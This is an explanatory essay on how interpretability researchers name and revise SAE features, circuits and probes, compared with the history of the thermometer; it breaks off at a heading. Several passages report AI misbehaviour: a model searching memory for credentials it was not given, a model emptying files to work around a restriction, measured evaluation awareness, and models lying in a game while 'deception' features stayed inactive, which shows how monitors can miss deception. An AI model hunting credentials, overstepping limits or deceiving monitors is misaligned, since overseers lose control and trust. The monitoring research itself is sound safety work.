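# How to revise the names of features, circuits and probes in neural networks as evidence accumulates

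## What is named inside a neural network, and why the names change

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Researchers find a piece of a trained network that seems to do a recognisable job and give it a name, such as a "plural nouns" feature, an "induction head" or a "deception" probe. The names then appear in papers, public databases and safety reports, where other people rely on them without repeating the work behind them. Quite a few names turn out to fit badly because they cover too much, too little, or two unlike things at once. Correcting them is hard because researchers can only examine the named piece with the same kinds of tools they used to name it.

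Names are needed because nobody designs the inside of a language model. As Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains, developers start with random values for the model's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that describe its internal connections. An algorithm then adjusts those values over trillions of attempts at predicting the next word, so that the predictions improve. Anyone with access to the finished model can read every number in it, but the numbers come without a description of what any of them are for.

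### The parts, in a toy example

This example uses an invented model so small that its internal state at each word is a pair of numbers. Its input is "The keys to the cabinet". The next word should be "are" because the subject is "keys", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular.

The model turns each word into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations. Unlike the model's parameters, they change from one text to the next. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer adds its output to a running total, so the state at any depth is the starting list plus the outputs of all the layers so far.

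Suppose the activation is (4, −3) at "key" and (7, 1) at "keys". Both numbers change with the plural, so neither alone is a plural detector. Subtracting the first activation from the second gives (3, 4), and scaling that to length one gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). A researcher can measure how strongly an activation points that way by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products. The result is 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 1 = 5 for "keys" and 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0 for "key". If other plural nouns also score high and singular nouns score near zero, the researcher would call the direction a feature and label it "plural nouns".

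Researchers looked for directions because individual neurons, the single units of a network, were hard to interpret. Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes the most famous case, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation has been superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share neurons.

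Real activations contain thousands of numbers, and nobody knows beforehand which directions matter. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network used to find candidates. It learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary of directions, often tens of thousands of them. In the toy model, it might rewrite (7, 1) as 5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 5 × (0.8, −0.6), where the second item stands for keys as objects, regardless of how many there are. The items have numbers but no names at first. To name item 4312, for example, a person or (more often now) another language model looks at the texts on which it scores highest and writes a label such as "plural nouns".

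The plural information is now at "keys", but the model has to choose its next word at "cabinet". Attention heads can move information between positions. A head assigns a weight to each position up to the current one and copies a transformed, weighted mixture of the information at those positions to the current one. A head that puts most of its weight on "keys" would therefore copy the plural information to "cabinet". The feature, the head and whatever later component raises the probability of "are" together make up a circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a part of the network's computational graph that contributes to some behaviour, with components or features as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges.

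To build a probe, a researcher first chooses a property, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. The researcher then collects sentences of both kinds and trains a simple classifier to tell them apart using the model's activations at the word "cabinet". If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it.

Researchers test whether the model uses the plural direction by changing the activation. Subtracting five units of that direction from (7, 1) leaves (4, −3), the activation for "key". If the model now continues with "is", the direction mattered for that sentence. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret, because Quanta Magazine reports that in some models other components take over the function of a part that researchers have switched off.

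### Three levels of name

The names in this example sit at different levels, and it matters which one a researcher is revising.

General terms such as "feature" and "circuit" are at the top. "Feature" has at least three definitions in current use. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activation both predict a concept and have a causal bearing on it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, count any subspace of the network's representations as a feature and leave it to further evidence whether it means anything. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for a unit in the SAE's own layer. If removing item 4312 had no effect on the toy model's output, it would stop being a feature by the first definition but remain one by the other two.

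An ambiguity also affects all of these. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use "feature" sometimes for the thing inside the model and sometimes for the property in the world that it stands for. Philosophers call these the vehicle and the content of a representation. In the toy model, the vehicle is the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the content is being a plural noun. Two researchers who disagree about "the plural feature" may disagree about where the model stores plurality, or about whether the direction they are studying represents plurality.

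Types are more specific than the general terms, and they group similar items across many models. An induction head, for example, is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If "Ada Lovelace" occurred earlier and the text has just reached "Ada" again, the head raises the probability of "Lovelace". A type needs a criterion for membership, but the criterion can be loose. Barez and colleagues list the induction head among circuits because two attention heads in different layers together produce the behaviour, so the singular "head" is a little misleading.

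Labels are the lowest level of naming, and each applies to one item in one dictionary for one model. The label "Feature 4312, plural nouns" doesn't describe item 4312 in any other dictionary, and a new SAE trained on the same model may contain no matching item. A bad label is easy to fix if someone notices it, but a change in what "feature" means affects how to read hundreds of earlier papers.

### Word, instrument and claim

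A name at any of these levels combines a word, an instrument (the whole procedure that determines what the word applies to), and a claim about what the named thing does. For item 4312, the word is "plural nouns", the instrument is the SAE with its labelling procedure and the score that counts as active, and the claim might be that the model uses this item to choose between "is" and "are".

Joshi and colleagues use two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, to illustrate why the instrument belongs in the list. The filings look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. In the same way, what researchers can distinguish inside a network depends on what they are able to do to it. Joshi and colleagues also sort claims by the evidence they need, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An associational claim is that activations and behaviour go together. An interventional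 claim is that changing the activations changes the behaviour under the conditions tested. A counterfactual claim is about what would have happened on a particular input had the activation been different. They complain that researchers often state a stronger kind of claim than their evidence supports. For instance, an automated label may predict quite well when a feature will activate on new text. This supports an association but doesn't show that the model uses the feature as the label suggests, though people tend to read the label that way.

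The word, the instrument and the claim can each change while the other two stay the same. The AI company Anthropic's safety documents from 2026 contain an example of each kind of change.

Anthropic renamed the "activation oracle", a tool that turns activations into short written summaries, to "activation verbalizer" without changing the technique. According to its April system card for the model Claude Mythos Preview, it did so because another research group was using the older name for a method with a different kind of training.

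Anthropic changed how it measured "evaluation awareness", a model's internal representation that it is being tested, but kept the name. In April it used probes and the activation verbalizer, and found evaluation awareness in some form in 7.6% of the test turns it examined, with another 9.4% too ambiguous to classify. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 relied on an AI investigator equipped with a natural language autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built the autoencoder in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* by pairing the verbalizer with a second model that tries to reconstruct the activation from the verbalizer's text. The investigator read mostly transcripts that other monitoring had already flagged, and it reported patterns of behaviour. Readers therefore can't directly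 compare the two findings to learn whether the newer model is more aware of being tested.

In the remaining case, the claim changed. Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory in one session for credentials nobody had given it, while a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active. When Anthropic amplified the feature, the searching dropped sharply, often because the model stopped, flagged the task as unsafe and refused. Turning the feature down also reduced the searching, but then the model pursued the task by ordinary means. Anthropic interprets the feature as encoding both the idea of the unsafe action and a negative attitude to it. The evidence for the negative attitude is suggestive at best: the ten emotion directions most similar to the feature are all negative, but the closest has a cosine similarity of only 0.13, where 1 means identical. The label may accurately describe when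 the feature fires, but anyone who had inferred from it that amplifying the feature would make the behaviour worse would have been wrong.

### What depends on a name

Most readers of a label never see the activations. They see the word, and act on it.

Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview during training shows how much can depend on a feature's name. An automated pipeline picked out SAE features for a list of concepts chosen in advance, including deception, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and distress. It flagged any transcript in which one of these features reached the 99th percentile of its usual range. A feature labelled "deception" may respond to the topic as readily as to the act, so a further step discarded cases where the feature had fired for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading a text about deception. People then reviewed the most worrying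 of the remaining cases.

In one flagged episode, the model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without a tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active as it considered this. Anthropic concluded that the model internally represented ignoring the restriction as morally wrong, and worried about what training on such episodes might teach. That inference depends mostly on the label. If the same feature had been labelled "apologising for a workaround", the episode would look like a minor bug.

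An auditor who relies on a "deception" label needs the labeled feature to activate when the model deceives. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) put models into a game where lying about their role was the easiest way to win, and most of the features with labels like "deception and betrayal" did not activate during the lies. The experiments were small, and the researchers call them preliminary. The results leave open whether the labels were wrong or strategic lying doesn't show up in single features. Either way, an auditor could not take an inactive "deception" feature as a sign of honesty. Probes raise a similar worry, which is more urgent now that companies propose to run them as live monitors, as Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) does.

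Names also affect reports that something is absent. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that announces "we found no deception circuit" after examining 30% of a model's computations, when the circuit could be in the other 70%. They also imagine a team that inspects the thousand features whose descriptions sound most malicious and finds nothing, because the features that matter have harmless-sounding descriptions. They recommend stating what was searched, for example by saying that no such circuit turned up among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores (estimates of how much each one contributed to the output).

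### The possible revisions

When evidence goes against a name, researchers have six basic moves. In the toy model they look like this:

- Narrow: "plural nouns" becomes "English plural nouns", because the feature ignores French ones.
- Widen: "plural nouns" becomes "plurality", because the feature also fires on "they" and "several".
- Split: "plural nouns" gives way to two names, because the feature does one job in prose and an unrelated one in computer code.
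- Merge: "plural animals" and "plural tools" become one name, because the two features do the same work.
- Rename: "plural nouns" becomes "plural-noun direction", which picks out the same thing and only avoids a confusion.
- Withdraw: the label goes and nothing replaces it, because it fits randomly chosen features equally well.

In practice, a revision can itself need revising. Barez and colleagues describe three papers that carefully reverse-engineered small networks trained on group operations, which are mathematical rules for combining elements, such as performing one shuffle of a deck after another. The first, in 2023, explained the algorithm these networks learn in terms of one branch of algebra. The second, in 2024, argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. The third, in 2025, showed that both explanations were incomplete and offered a framework that incorporated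 them.

General terms may also need revising. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image model in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and this example introduced superposition to the field. Cammarata now argues that they misread it. If the network were storing the car feature in the dog neurons, some later neuron should recover it from their combination, and none does. If Cammarata is right, the term "superposition" does not apply to the example that introduced it. Whether to drop the term for large language models too is a separate question. Cammarata's evidence there is so far limited to preliminary audits, and the essay presents the idea as a working hypothesis.

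## How the thermometer and the concept of temperature were improved together

The word "temperature" was once in much the same position as the names in interpretability are now. In 1600 people judged heat by touch and had no instrument to check their judgement against. Three centuries later physicists had a temperature scale that did not depend on touch or on the behaviour of any particular substance. They got there by revising the instrument and the meaning of the word in turn, with only the previous, faulty version to work from at each stage. The philosopher Hasok Chang reconstructed this history in a 2004 book, and the lecture slides in NYU's *Inventing Temperature* present its main evidence.

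### From touch to fixed points

People can roughly rank things by how hot they feel, with fire above bathwater and bathwater above snow. The thermoscope, which came into use in the early 1600s, also let them rank things by hotness. It was a glass bulb of air whose neck stood in water. When the air warmed, it expanded and pushed the water down the neck. A thermoscope has no numbers, so it can show that one thing is hotter than another but not by how much.

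People trusted the thermoscope because it agreed with touch in clear cases, but in less clear cases the two began to disagree. Someone who holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, feels that water as cool with the first hand and warm with the second, while the thermoscope gives a single reading. Galileo's friend Sagredo reported in 1615 that well water was warmer in summer than in winter, although it feels warmer in winter. Later observers found that caves also feel warmer in winter but are not.

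People first trusted thermoscopes because the readings agreed with their sense of hot and cold, yet they later used thermoscopes to correct that sense. Chang explains how this was possible with a "principle of respect". A new standard has to agree with the old one well enough to count as a standard for the same thing, but it doesn't have to agree everywhere. Nobody would have accepted a thermoscope that showed snow as hotter than fire, but once it was right in such easy cases, people could rely on it over sensation in harder ones.

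Norsen (2010), in *Scientific Cumulativity and Conceptual Change*, thinks this misdescribes what happened. How warm something feels depends on its temperature, but also on its material, its texture, how fast it moves past the skin and the state of the hand. A block of metal and a block of wood left out overnight feel unequally cold at the same temperature. On this view the hands in the lukewarm water made no mistake. They registered perceived warmth, and the thermoscope registered one of its causes. The first users didn't notice the difference because they compared things like two glasses of water, where the other causes were equal. They needed a separate concept of temperature only when caves, wells and moving air pulled the two apart. (An experiment reported in 1710 found that blowing air on a thermometer with a bellows left its reading unchanged.)

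Chang's version is a correction that keeps the same name, and Norsen's is a split. A correction discards the old observations as errors, whereas a split keeps them as good evidence about something else. Norsen's version fits the cave example better, because a cave does feel warm in winter and there is a good explanation of why.

To put numbers on a thermoscope, makers needed fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature. Edmond Halley complained in 1693 that each workman used his own standard. Proposed fixed points included the first night frost, melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory and the hottest water a person could keep a hand in.

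Boiling water seemed a much better fixed point, but its temperature varies with air pressure, so a committee that the Royal Society formed in 1776 recommended a standard pressure. The boiling temperature also depends on the vessel. Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found in 1812 that water boiled at 100.000 °C in metal and 101.232 °C in glass, and that adding iron filings to the glass vessel brought it back to 100.000 °C. Jean-André De Luc had earlier suspected that dissolved air was producing bubbles before true boiling began, so he spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to get the air out. The purified water reached 112.2 °C before it boiled.

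Henry Cavendish recommended holding the thermometer in the steam rather than in the boiling water. In 1842 François Marcet confirmed that the steam's temperature was steadier. When water boiled at more than 105 °C, the steam above it was only a few tenths of a degree over 100 °C. Around 1880 John Aitken found that steam without dust in it can stay steam below the temperature at which it usually condenses. Instrument makers had unknowingly relied on the dust in ordinary air to keep the steam point steady, and on the air in ordinary water to keep the boiling point fairly steady.

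Chang concludes that people have to manufacture fixed points. In *How scientists made temperature measurable*, Granados Mateo distinguishes this from the idea that scientists invented the boiling point by agreement. Scientists learned which vessels, pressures and positions made boiling repeatable, but whether any arrangement worked depended on nature. Similarly, a feature label may be stable on ordinary text because of some property of that text that nobody has noticed.

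### The coordination problem

Two fixed points determine where 0 and 100 go on a thermometer, but not where the degrees between them go. If you divide the distance between the marks into a hundred equal parts, thermometers filled with different liquids give different readings. Each row of this table, from NYU's slides on Chang, shows the readings of three thermometers in the same situation, in degrees Celsius.

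| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The three thermometers give the same order for the situations but different steps between them. Every step is 25 degrees by the mercury thermometer. By alcohol the steps are 22, 22, 26 and 30 degrees, and by water they are 5, 21, 31 and 43. The table doesn't show which thermometer is right. Water expands unevenly if mercury is the standard, but someone who took water as the standard could say the same of mercury, since it covers a quarter of its scale while the temperature rises by only 5 degrees.

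Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means to do with laws). Its other name, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains, is the problem of coordination. It has four steps:

1. We want to measure a quantity X.
2. We can't observe X directly, so we infer it from a quantity Y that we can observe.
3. The inference needs a law that gives X as a function of Y, or X = f(Y).
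4. We can't discover or test the form of f by experiment, because that would require knowing X and Y separately, and X is what we are trying to find out.

Here X is temperature, Y is the height of the liquid, and f is the assumption that equal rises in height mean equal rises in temperature.

De Luc tried to avoid the fourth step by preparing water at a known temperature. If equal amounts of water at the freezing and boiling points are mixed in an insulated vessel, the mixture ought to be halfway between them, which was 40 on De Luc's scale of 0 to 80. In this mixture, the mercury thermometer read 38.6, olive oil 37.8, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2. De Luc took this as strong support for mercury.

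The calculation assumes, though, that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree it warms. John Dalton thought this amount varied and that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc supposed. René-Just Haüy, starting from a different theory of heat, concluded that they were cooler. De Luc had replaced an assumption about mercury with one about water, and checking the new assumption would also have required a thermometer.

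According to *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* (Tal, 2013), Ernst Mach held that there is no fact about which fluid expands evenly, because "equal temperature intervals" has no definite meaning until people choose a standard fluid. Percy Bridgman went further and identified each concept with the operation that measures it. On his view, length measured by ruler and length measured by light signal are two concepts and strictly should have two names, although he allowed one name for both as long as their results agreed within experimental error.

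Applied to neural networks, Bridgman's rule would give a "deception" probe and a "deception" feature different names until someone had shown that they agree. That would be a useful habit, but the rule has a serious problem as a theory of meaning, because if an instrument defines the concept it measures, its measurements of that concept can never be wrong. Tal objects to Mach's side on historical grounds. In the cases philosophers have studied closely, scientists chose their standards after long experimental work and improved them gradually.

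### What Regnault tested

Henri Victor Regnault, who published his main results in 1847, required only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other even when they were built differently. Chang calls this requirement comparability. Regnault could apply it without trying to find out which thermometer was correct. It depends on the general assumption that a real physical property can't have two values in the same situation, which is called the principle of single value. If two mercury thermometers give different readings in the same bath, at most one reading can be the temperature.

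Mercury thermometers did badly because their readings depended on the glass they were made of. When an air thermometer read 350 °C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal from Choisy-le-Roi read 360.5 and one made of ordinary glass read 354.0, although the two agreed at 0 and 100. At 250 °C, thermometers made of four kinds of glass gave readings from 250.05 to 253.00. The glass expanded as well as the mercury, and different glasses expanded differently.

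Regnault then compared air thermometers containing air at different densities. Up to about 340 °C, two of them never differed by more than 0.29 degrees. He decided to use only air thermometers above 100 °C.

The result shows that "the reading of a mercury thermometer" was ambiguous at high temperatures because it didn't specify the type of glass. It also shows that changing the density of the air made very little difference to an air thermometer's reading. It doesn't show that air expands evenly with temperature, because if air expanded too fast at high temperatures, every air thermometer would be wrong by the same amount and they would still agree. The *Measurement in Science* entry makes the general point that instruments may agree because they share a bias. The result also didn't extend to every gas. When Regnault compared an air thermometer with one that used another gas, the two were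 2.95 degrees apart by about 320 °C.

Regnault also had to correct for the air in the thin connecting tubes, and he measured its temperature with mercury thermometers, the type that had just failed. This was awkward, but Chang argues that the tubes held so little air that an error there hardly affected the result, and that mercury thermometers agreed well enough at the moderate temperatures involved. He adds that the test was whether the final readings matched, which didn't require a separate justification for every part of the apparatus.

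Chang values the test because it needed almost no theory. De Luc's mixtures depended on a disputed claim about heat, while Regnault's comparisons hardly involved any claim about heat. But comparability may not single out one type of thermometer, since two types could each pass and still disagree with each other, or every type could fail. Regnault could also always have varied one more thing, so he had to judge when to stop.

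### Taking the name outside its range

A thermometer that works between the freezing and boiling points of water may fail outside that range without any sign of trouble. In Siberia between 1733 and 1743, Johann Gmelin recorded −120 °F (about −84 °C) and remarked that the thermometer, unlike the senses, could not be deceived. But the mercury had frozen, and a person can still read a number off a frozen column. Later measurements put mercury's freezing point near −40 °F (−40 °C).

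In 1837, Claude Pouillet measured low temperatures with several instruments that worked on different principles. According to NYU's slides, he first checked that a thermocouple, which produces an electric current when its junction changes temperature, agreed with an air thermometer. He then used the thermocouple to measure the freezing point of mercury as −40.5 °C, and six alcohol thermometers gave readings within half a degree of that.

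In 1782, the potter Josiah Wedgwood invented a scale for high temperatures based on how much small clay pieces shrank in a kiln. He used the expansion of a piece of silver to connect it to Fahrenheit's scale and concluded that one clay degree equalled 130 Fahrenheit degrees. This put the melting point of silver at 4,717 °F, but the modern value is about 1,760 °F. Wedgwood's critics measured high temperatures using melting ice, the expansion of platinum and air, and rates of cooling. Chang argues that none of these methods was better founded than the clay at the time. Their main advantage was that they roughly agreed with one another, while the clay agreed with none of them.

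Chang draws two requirements from these episodes for extending a concept to a new range. Where the old and new standards both work, their results should match. And if the concept already has some meaning in the new range, the new standard should be consistent with that meaning. Potters, for example, knew that some kilns were hotter than others long before they could say by how much. The same requirements apply when someone extends a label tested on short English texts to computer code or to a larger model. If they aren't met, a probe could produce an error like Gmelin's reading, because it also returns a number even for kinds of input it can't handle.

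### Thomson's absolute temperature

All these instruments tied temperature to the behaviour of some substance, and William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a definition that didn't depend on any substance. He started from Sadi Carnot's theory of an ideal heat engine, which takes in heat at a hot place, does work and gives out heat at a cold place. Carnot had argued that the efficiency of such an engine depends only on the two temperatures, whatever substance it contains. In 1848 Thomson proposed choosing the degrees so that a unit of heat descending by one degree would always yield the same amount of work. A reading of 200 on the air thermometer became about 180 on this scale.

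Then James Joule persuaded Thomson that heat turns into work. Carnot had assumed that all the heat passes through the engine, as water passes through a mill, so the theory behind the 1848 definition needed repair. In 1854 Thomson gave a new one, in which the ratio of two temperatures equals the ratio of the heat taken in at one to the heat given out at the other:

T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂

If an ideal engine takes in 4 units of heat and gives out 3, its hot end is 4/3 as hot as its cold end, for instance 400 degrees against 300. Thomson and Joule calculated that this scale stayed very close to the air thermometer, differing by only about 0.4 degrees at 300 °C. Thomson had preferred a definition that kept near existing practice, another example of the principle of respect. But the phrase "absolute temperature" stayed the same while its meaning shifted by almost 20 degrees at the 200 mark, so a reader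 in 1855 needed to know which definition the writer was using.

Nobody can build an ideal engine, so using Thomson's definition still required an instrument. A thermometer filled with an ideal gas would match his scale exactly, but real gases depart from the ideal. Joule and Thomson could estimate by how much from the slight cooling of a gas forced through a narrow opening. However, they had to measure that cooling with the same thermometers they wanted to correct.

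NYU's slides set out the way through, which Chang credits to Hugh Callendar and Henri Louis Le Chatelier in 1887. They wrote the law for a real gas as

pv = (1 − φ)RT

where p is pressure, v volume, R a constant and T absolute temperature. The correction φ would be zero for an ideal gas. For air, the experiments gave

φ = 0.001173 (p/p₀)(T₀/T)³

where p₀ is standard pressure and T₀ is the absolute temperature of melting ice. The formula for the correction contains T, the unknown. So they put in the uncorrected air reading, calculated φ, used it to recalibrate the air thermometer, and could then repeat the process with the better reading.

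A poor starting temperature does little harm here because the result depends only weakly on it. At 300 °C and standard pressure, φ is about one part in 8,000, and an error of 0.4 degrees in the starting temperature changes φ by roughly 0.2 percent of its value. The first correction therefore removes nearly all the error. Chang adds that this has to be checked for each gas, by confirming that the corrections keep shrinking and that different gases give the same corrected temperature.

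Historians disagree about how closely the concept of temperature followed the thermometer. Norsen dates the concept to the decades after the first thermometers. McCaskey (2020), in *History of 'temperature'*, examined how people used the word and found that the thermometer's invention had little effect on its use. Fahrenheit's reliable instrument and Thomson's effort to make the degree a proper unit mattered much more. *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement* (2011) credits Joseph Black with separating thermometers from thermoscopes around 1760. Fenby (1987), in *Heat*, also associates Black with the first clear distinction between heat and temperature. If McCaskey is right, people can use a new instrument for a century without changing the concept they attach to it.

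### Why this counted as progress

Chang calls this whole pattern epistemic iteration. Researchers begin with a standard they know is imperfect, use it to produce results, and use those results to build a better standard. The later stage depends on the earlier one but does not follow from it logically. NYU's slides describe two kinds of gain. In enrichment, researchers keep the old system and make it more precise or extend its coverage, as when they added numerical scales to thermoscopes. In self-correction, they change the old system because of what they learned by using it. Chang gives the example of someone who can see well enough through scratched glasses to notice the scratches.

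Chang also gives the example of a town with one bridge, where the street leading over it becomes Bridge Street. When the town builds more bridges and needs a name for each, the original becomes Bridge Street Bridge. The name came from a sensible series of decisions, even though it looks circular.

Epistemic iteration describes how the thermometer and the concept of temperature were improved together, without settling whether this brought anyone closer to the truth about temperature. Chang doesn't measure progress by closeness to the truth, because nobody can compare a thermometer directly with the true temperature. But people can judge whether a system has become more precise, more consistent, broader or better at explaining things. This view is a form of coherentism, in which beliefs support one another and none is a foundation for the rest.

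A community can't easily make its results agree by decree, because it can choose its procedure but not how well the procedure works. Eran Tal illustrates this with a thought experiment, which Papale (2024) repeats in *From the philosophy of measurement to the philosophy of classification*. Suppose the world's timekeepers used human pulses instead of atomic clocks, but kept the same procedure for combining them into a standard time. They could adjust the pulses into agreement, but the pulses would soon drift apart again. The adjustments would add up to hours a month at best, instead of a few nanoseconds.

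In *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, Isaac (2019) accepts the history but draws a stronger conclusion from this concession, that successful measurement still reveals something independent of human interests. Isaac's evidence is that successful measurements show convergence and precision. Convergence means that methods with different theoretical assumptions arrive at the same value. For example, Jean Perrin used the jiggling of particles in a fluid to calculate Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance. Robert Millikan got a similar value from the charge on oil drops, where the jiggling only interfered with the measurement. Precision means that repeated measurements fall closer and closer together. The argument relies on numbers because the distance between 354.0 and 360.5 was fixed before anyone built a thermometer, so researchers who redefine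 "boiling" still can't define a difference of 6.5 degrees as small.

Isaac claims only that agreement among the methods for measuring Avogadro's constant supports its value. The methods all assume that matter consists of particles, so their agreement can't prove that it does. Similarly, the boiling point of water and the freezing point of oxygen are real, stable points at definite distances from each other, and they would remain so if physicists replaced their whole theory of heat.

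Another explanation of the progress is that the effects used to judge temperature have a common cause. Fire makes things feel hot, melts ice and expands mercury, and a single underlying property that produces all these effects is a better guess than coincidence. On this account, coherence between instruments matters only because it is evidence of one cause behind their readings, and the name "temperature" should refer to that cause. Physicists later used kinetic theory to identify such a property in gases as the average energy of the molecules' motion from place to place.

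This account comes closest to what interpretability researchers want from a name, but its clear weakness is that measurements of two different properties will also agree if the properties rise and fall together. Perceived warmth and temperature did so as long as people compared glasses of water, and more such comparisons would not have separated them. Agreement is better evidence of a common cause when the instruments work on different principles and the situations vary widely. Agreement between Pouillet's thermocouple and alcohol thermometers is therefore better evidence than agreement between two air thermometers.

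### How far the case carries over

A label such as "plural nouns" puts an item in a category, and Isaac doesn't count that as measurement. Numbering students by the first letter of their names only sorts them, because the distances between the numbers mean nothing, unlike the differences between their heights. Isaac separates classification from measurement because people who classify things can always succeed by moving a category's boundary. When guinea pigs turn out to differ from typical rodents, biologists can narrow "rodent" or keep it wide, and neither choice produces a wrong number. An interpretability researcher who finds an example that doesn't fit "plural nouns" can likewise widen the label to "plurality".

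Papale argues that the coordination problem still applies to classification. Researchers can't directly observe whether an object belongs to a category. They have to infer it from the object's similarity to known members, and they can't independently check the link between similarity and membership. Papale's main case is the family tree of microbes, where two teams used the same data to place a newly identified group, Methanonatronarchaeia. One team made it the closest relative of the salt-loving Halobacteria. The other left out the fastest-changing parts of the sequences, arguing that they add noise, and placed the group much deeper in the tree. The first team replied that those parts may also carry information.

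Papale doubts that more data will resolve this, because different genes can have different histories. Both teams assumed that the answer must be a branching tree, although genes sometimes pass between lineages. Papale calls the combination of evolution by natural selection and a branching tree an amalgam, meaning that the two ideas have come to look inseparable although neither requires the other. Every iteration needs respect for earlier work, but that respect can also protect an assumption that should be dropped. Interpretability may have amalgams too. Labeling a feature combines two separate claims, that the network uses a direction and that the direction has a meaning a short English phrase can express.

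So the problem carries over to names in neural networks, but the phylogenetics case gives less reason to think that the remedy does. Regnault could say that one pair of thermometers differed by 6.5 degrees and another by 0.29, but the two teams of biologists had no such figure for how wrong a tree was. Neural networks fall somewhere in between. Isaac's definition allows measurement in any space with distances, and a feature's direction is a point in such a space, so we can measure how close the directions found by two methods are. We can also measure how much an intervention changes the model's output. We can't measure in the same way whether "plural nouns" is the right phrase for the direction.

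Tal doubts that repeated refinement can settle how to measure well-being with questionnaires in the way it settled how to measure temperature, because what should count as well-being is partly an ethical question. Feature names such as "deception" and "distress" raise the same problem. Even if better instruments showed that a feature responds to false statements made to gain an advantage, people could still disagree about whether a bluff in a game should count as deception.

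Researchers can also automate naming without producing anything like a thermometer. Suppose they examined many parts of a network, wrote explanations of them, and trained another network to produce similar explanations. The equivalent in 1600 would have been to collect people's reports of how hot things felt and train a machine to imitate them. The machine would have worked faster than a person feeling things by hand, but it would have repeated people's mistakes, such as reporting that caves are warmer in winter. A language model that reads a feature's top examples and writes a label is closer to this machine than to Regnault's instruments.

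A thermometer gives a number that means the same to everyone, whereas a feature label such as "guilt over wrongdoing" does not. People can also use the number to predict what will happen in many situations. If one object reads higher than another and they touch, the first will cool and the second will warm, whatever they are made of. A comparable instrument for neural networks would measure part of a model and give an equally simple result that researchers could use to predict the effect of changing that part, on new inputs and in new contexts. To build one, researchers would first have to find an equally dependable regularity. They can choose which properties to try to measure, but they have to discover which ones behave like temperature and which, like perceived warmth, mix several causes that usually vary together.

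## Giving a first name

A feature usually gets its first name from a language model that has read a few dozen short passages. According to *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a typical SAE has 16,384 to 262,144 features, while researchers who inspect features by hand tend to stop at around a hundred.

### How the labelling pipeline works

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version of the standard pipeline. It has three steps:

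1. Collect. They ran the model on 10 million tokens of text (a token is a word or piece of a word) and recorded where each feature was active and how strongly.
2. Describe. For each feature they picked 40 passages of 32 tokens, highlighted the words on which the feature was active, and had a second language model, the explainer, describe the common pattern.
3. Score. They gave the description to another model, the scorer, along with passages that did and didn't activate the feature. The better the scorer could tell them apart, the better the label.

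One feature was active in passages containing "circle back", "forced to retreat" and "regression". The explainer described it as verbs and prepositions of movement or change, often a return or reversal.

The label depends on which passages the explainer is given. Paulo and colleagues found that an explainer given only the passages with the strongest activations writes short, specific labels that miss weaker activations. Passages from the whole range of activations can produce labels too broad to be useful. If the toy model's item 4312 were most active on "dogs" and "horses" and less active on other plurals, the top passages alone would suggest "plural animals".

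There are also several ways to score a label, including detection, where the scorer judges whole passages, and fuzzing, where it judges whether the right words have been highlighted. A label that has the right words but the wrong context can do well at fuzzing and worse at detection. Scoring can cost more than labelling. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), 540 features cost about $5 to label and $45 to score.

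Kim and colleagues call the process a self-referential loop because language models both write and grade the labels. An explainer and a scorer with the same bias can agree on a bad label. Kim and colleagues therefore compare three explainers and three scoring methods, and have people review selected features.

Someone labelling by hand reads the same kind of passages, but can also look for patterns that an explainer tends to miss. For example, "freind", "adress" and "recieve" are all misspelled but have unrelated meanings. Labelling by hand is too slow for a whole dictionary, but it makes sense for the few features that a conclusion depends on.

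A newer method, *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), describes features without example passages. It inserts a feature's direction into a language model and trains the model's later layers to describe it. The trained model can also describe features from dictionaries it wasn't trained on. Somebody still has to check the descriptions against the features' behaviour.

### Naming by input or by output

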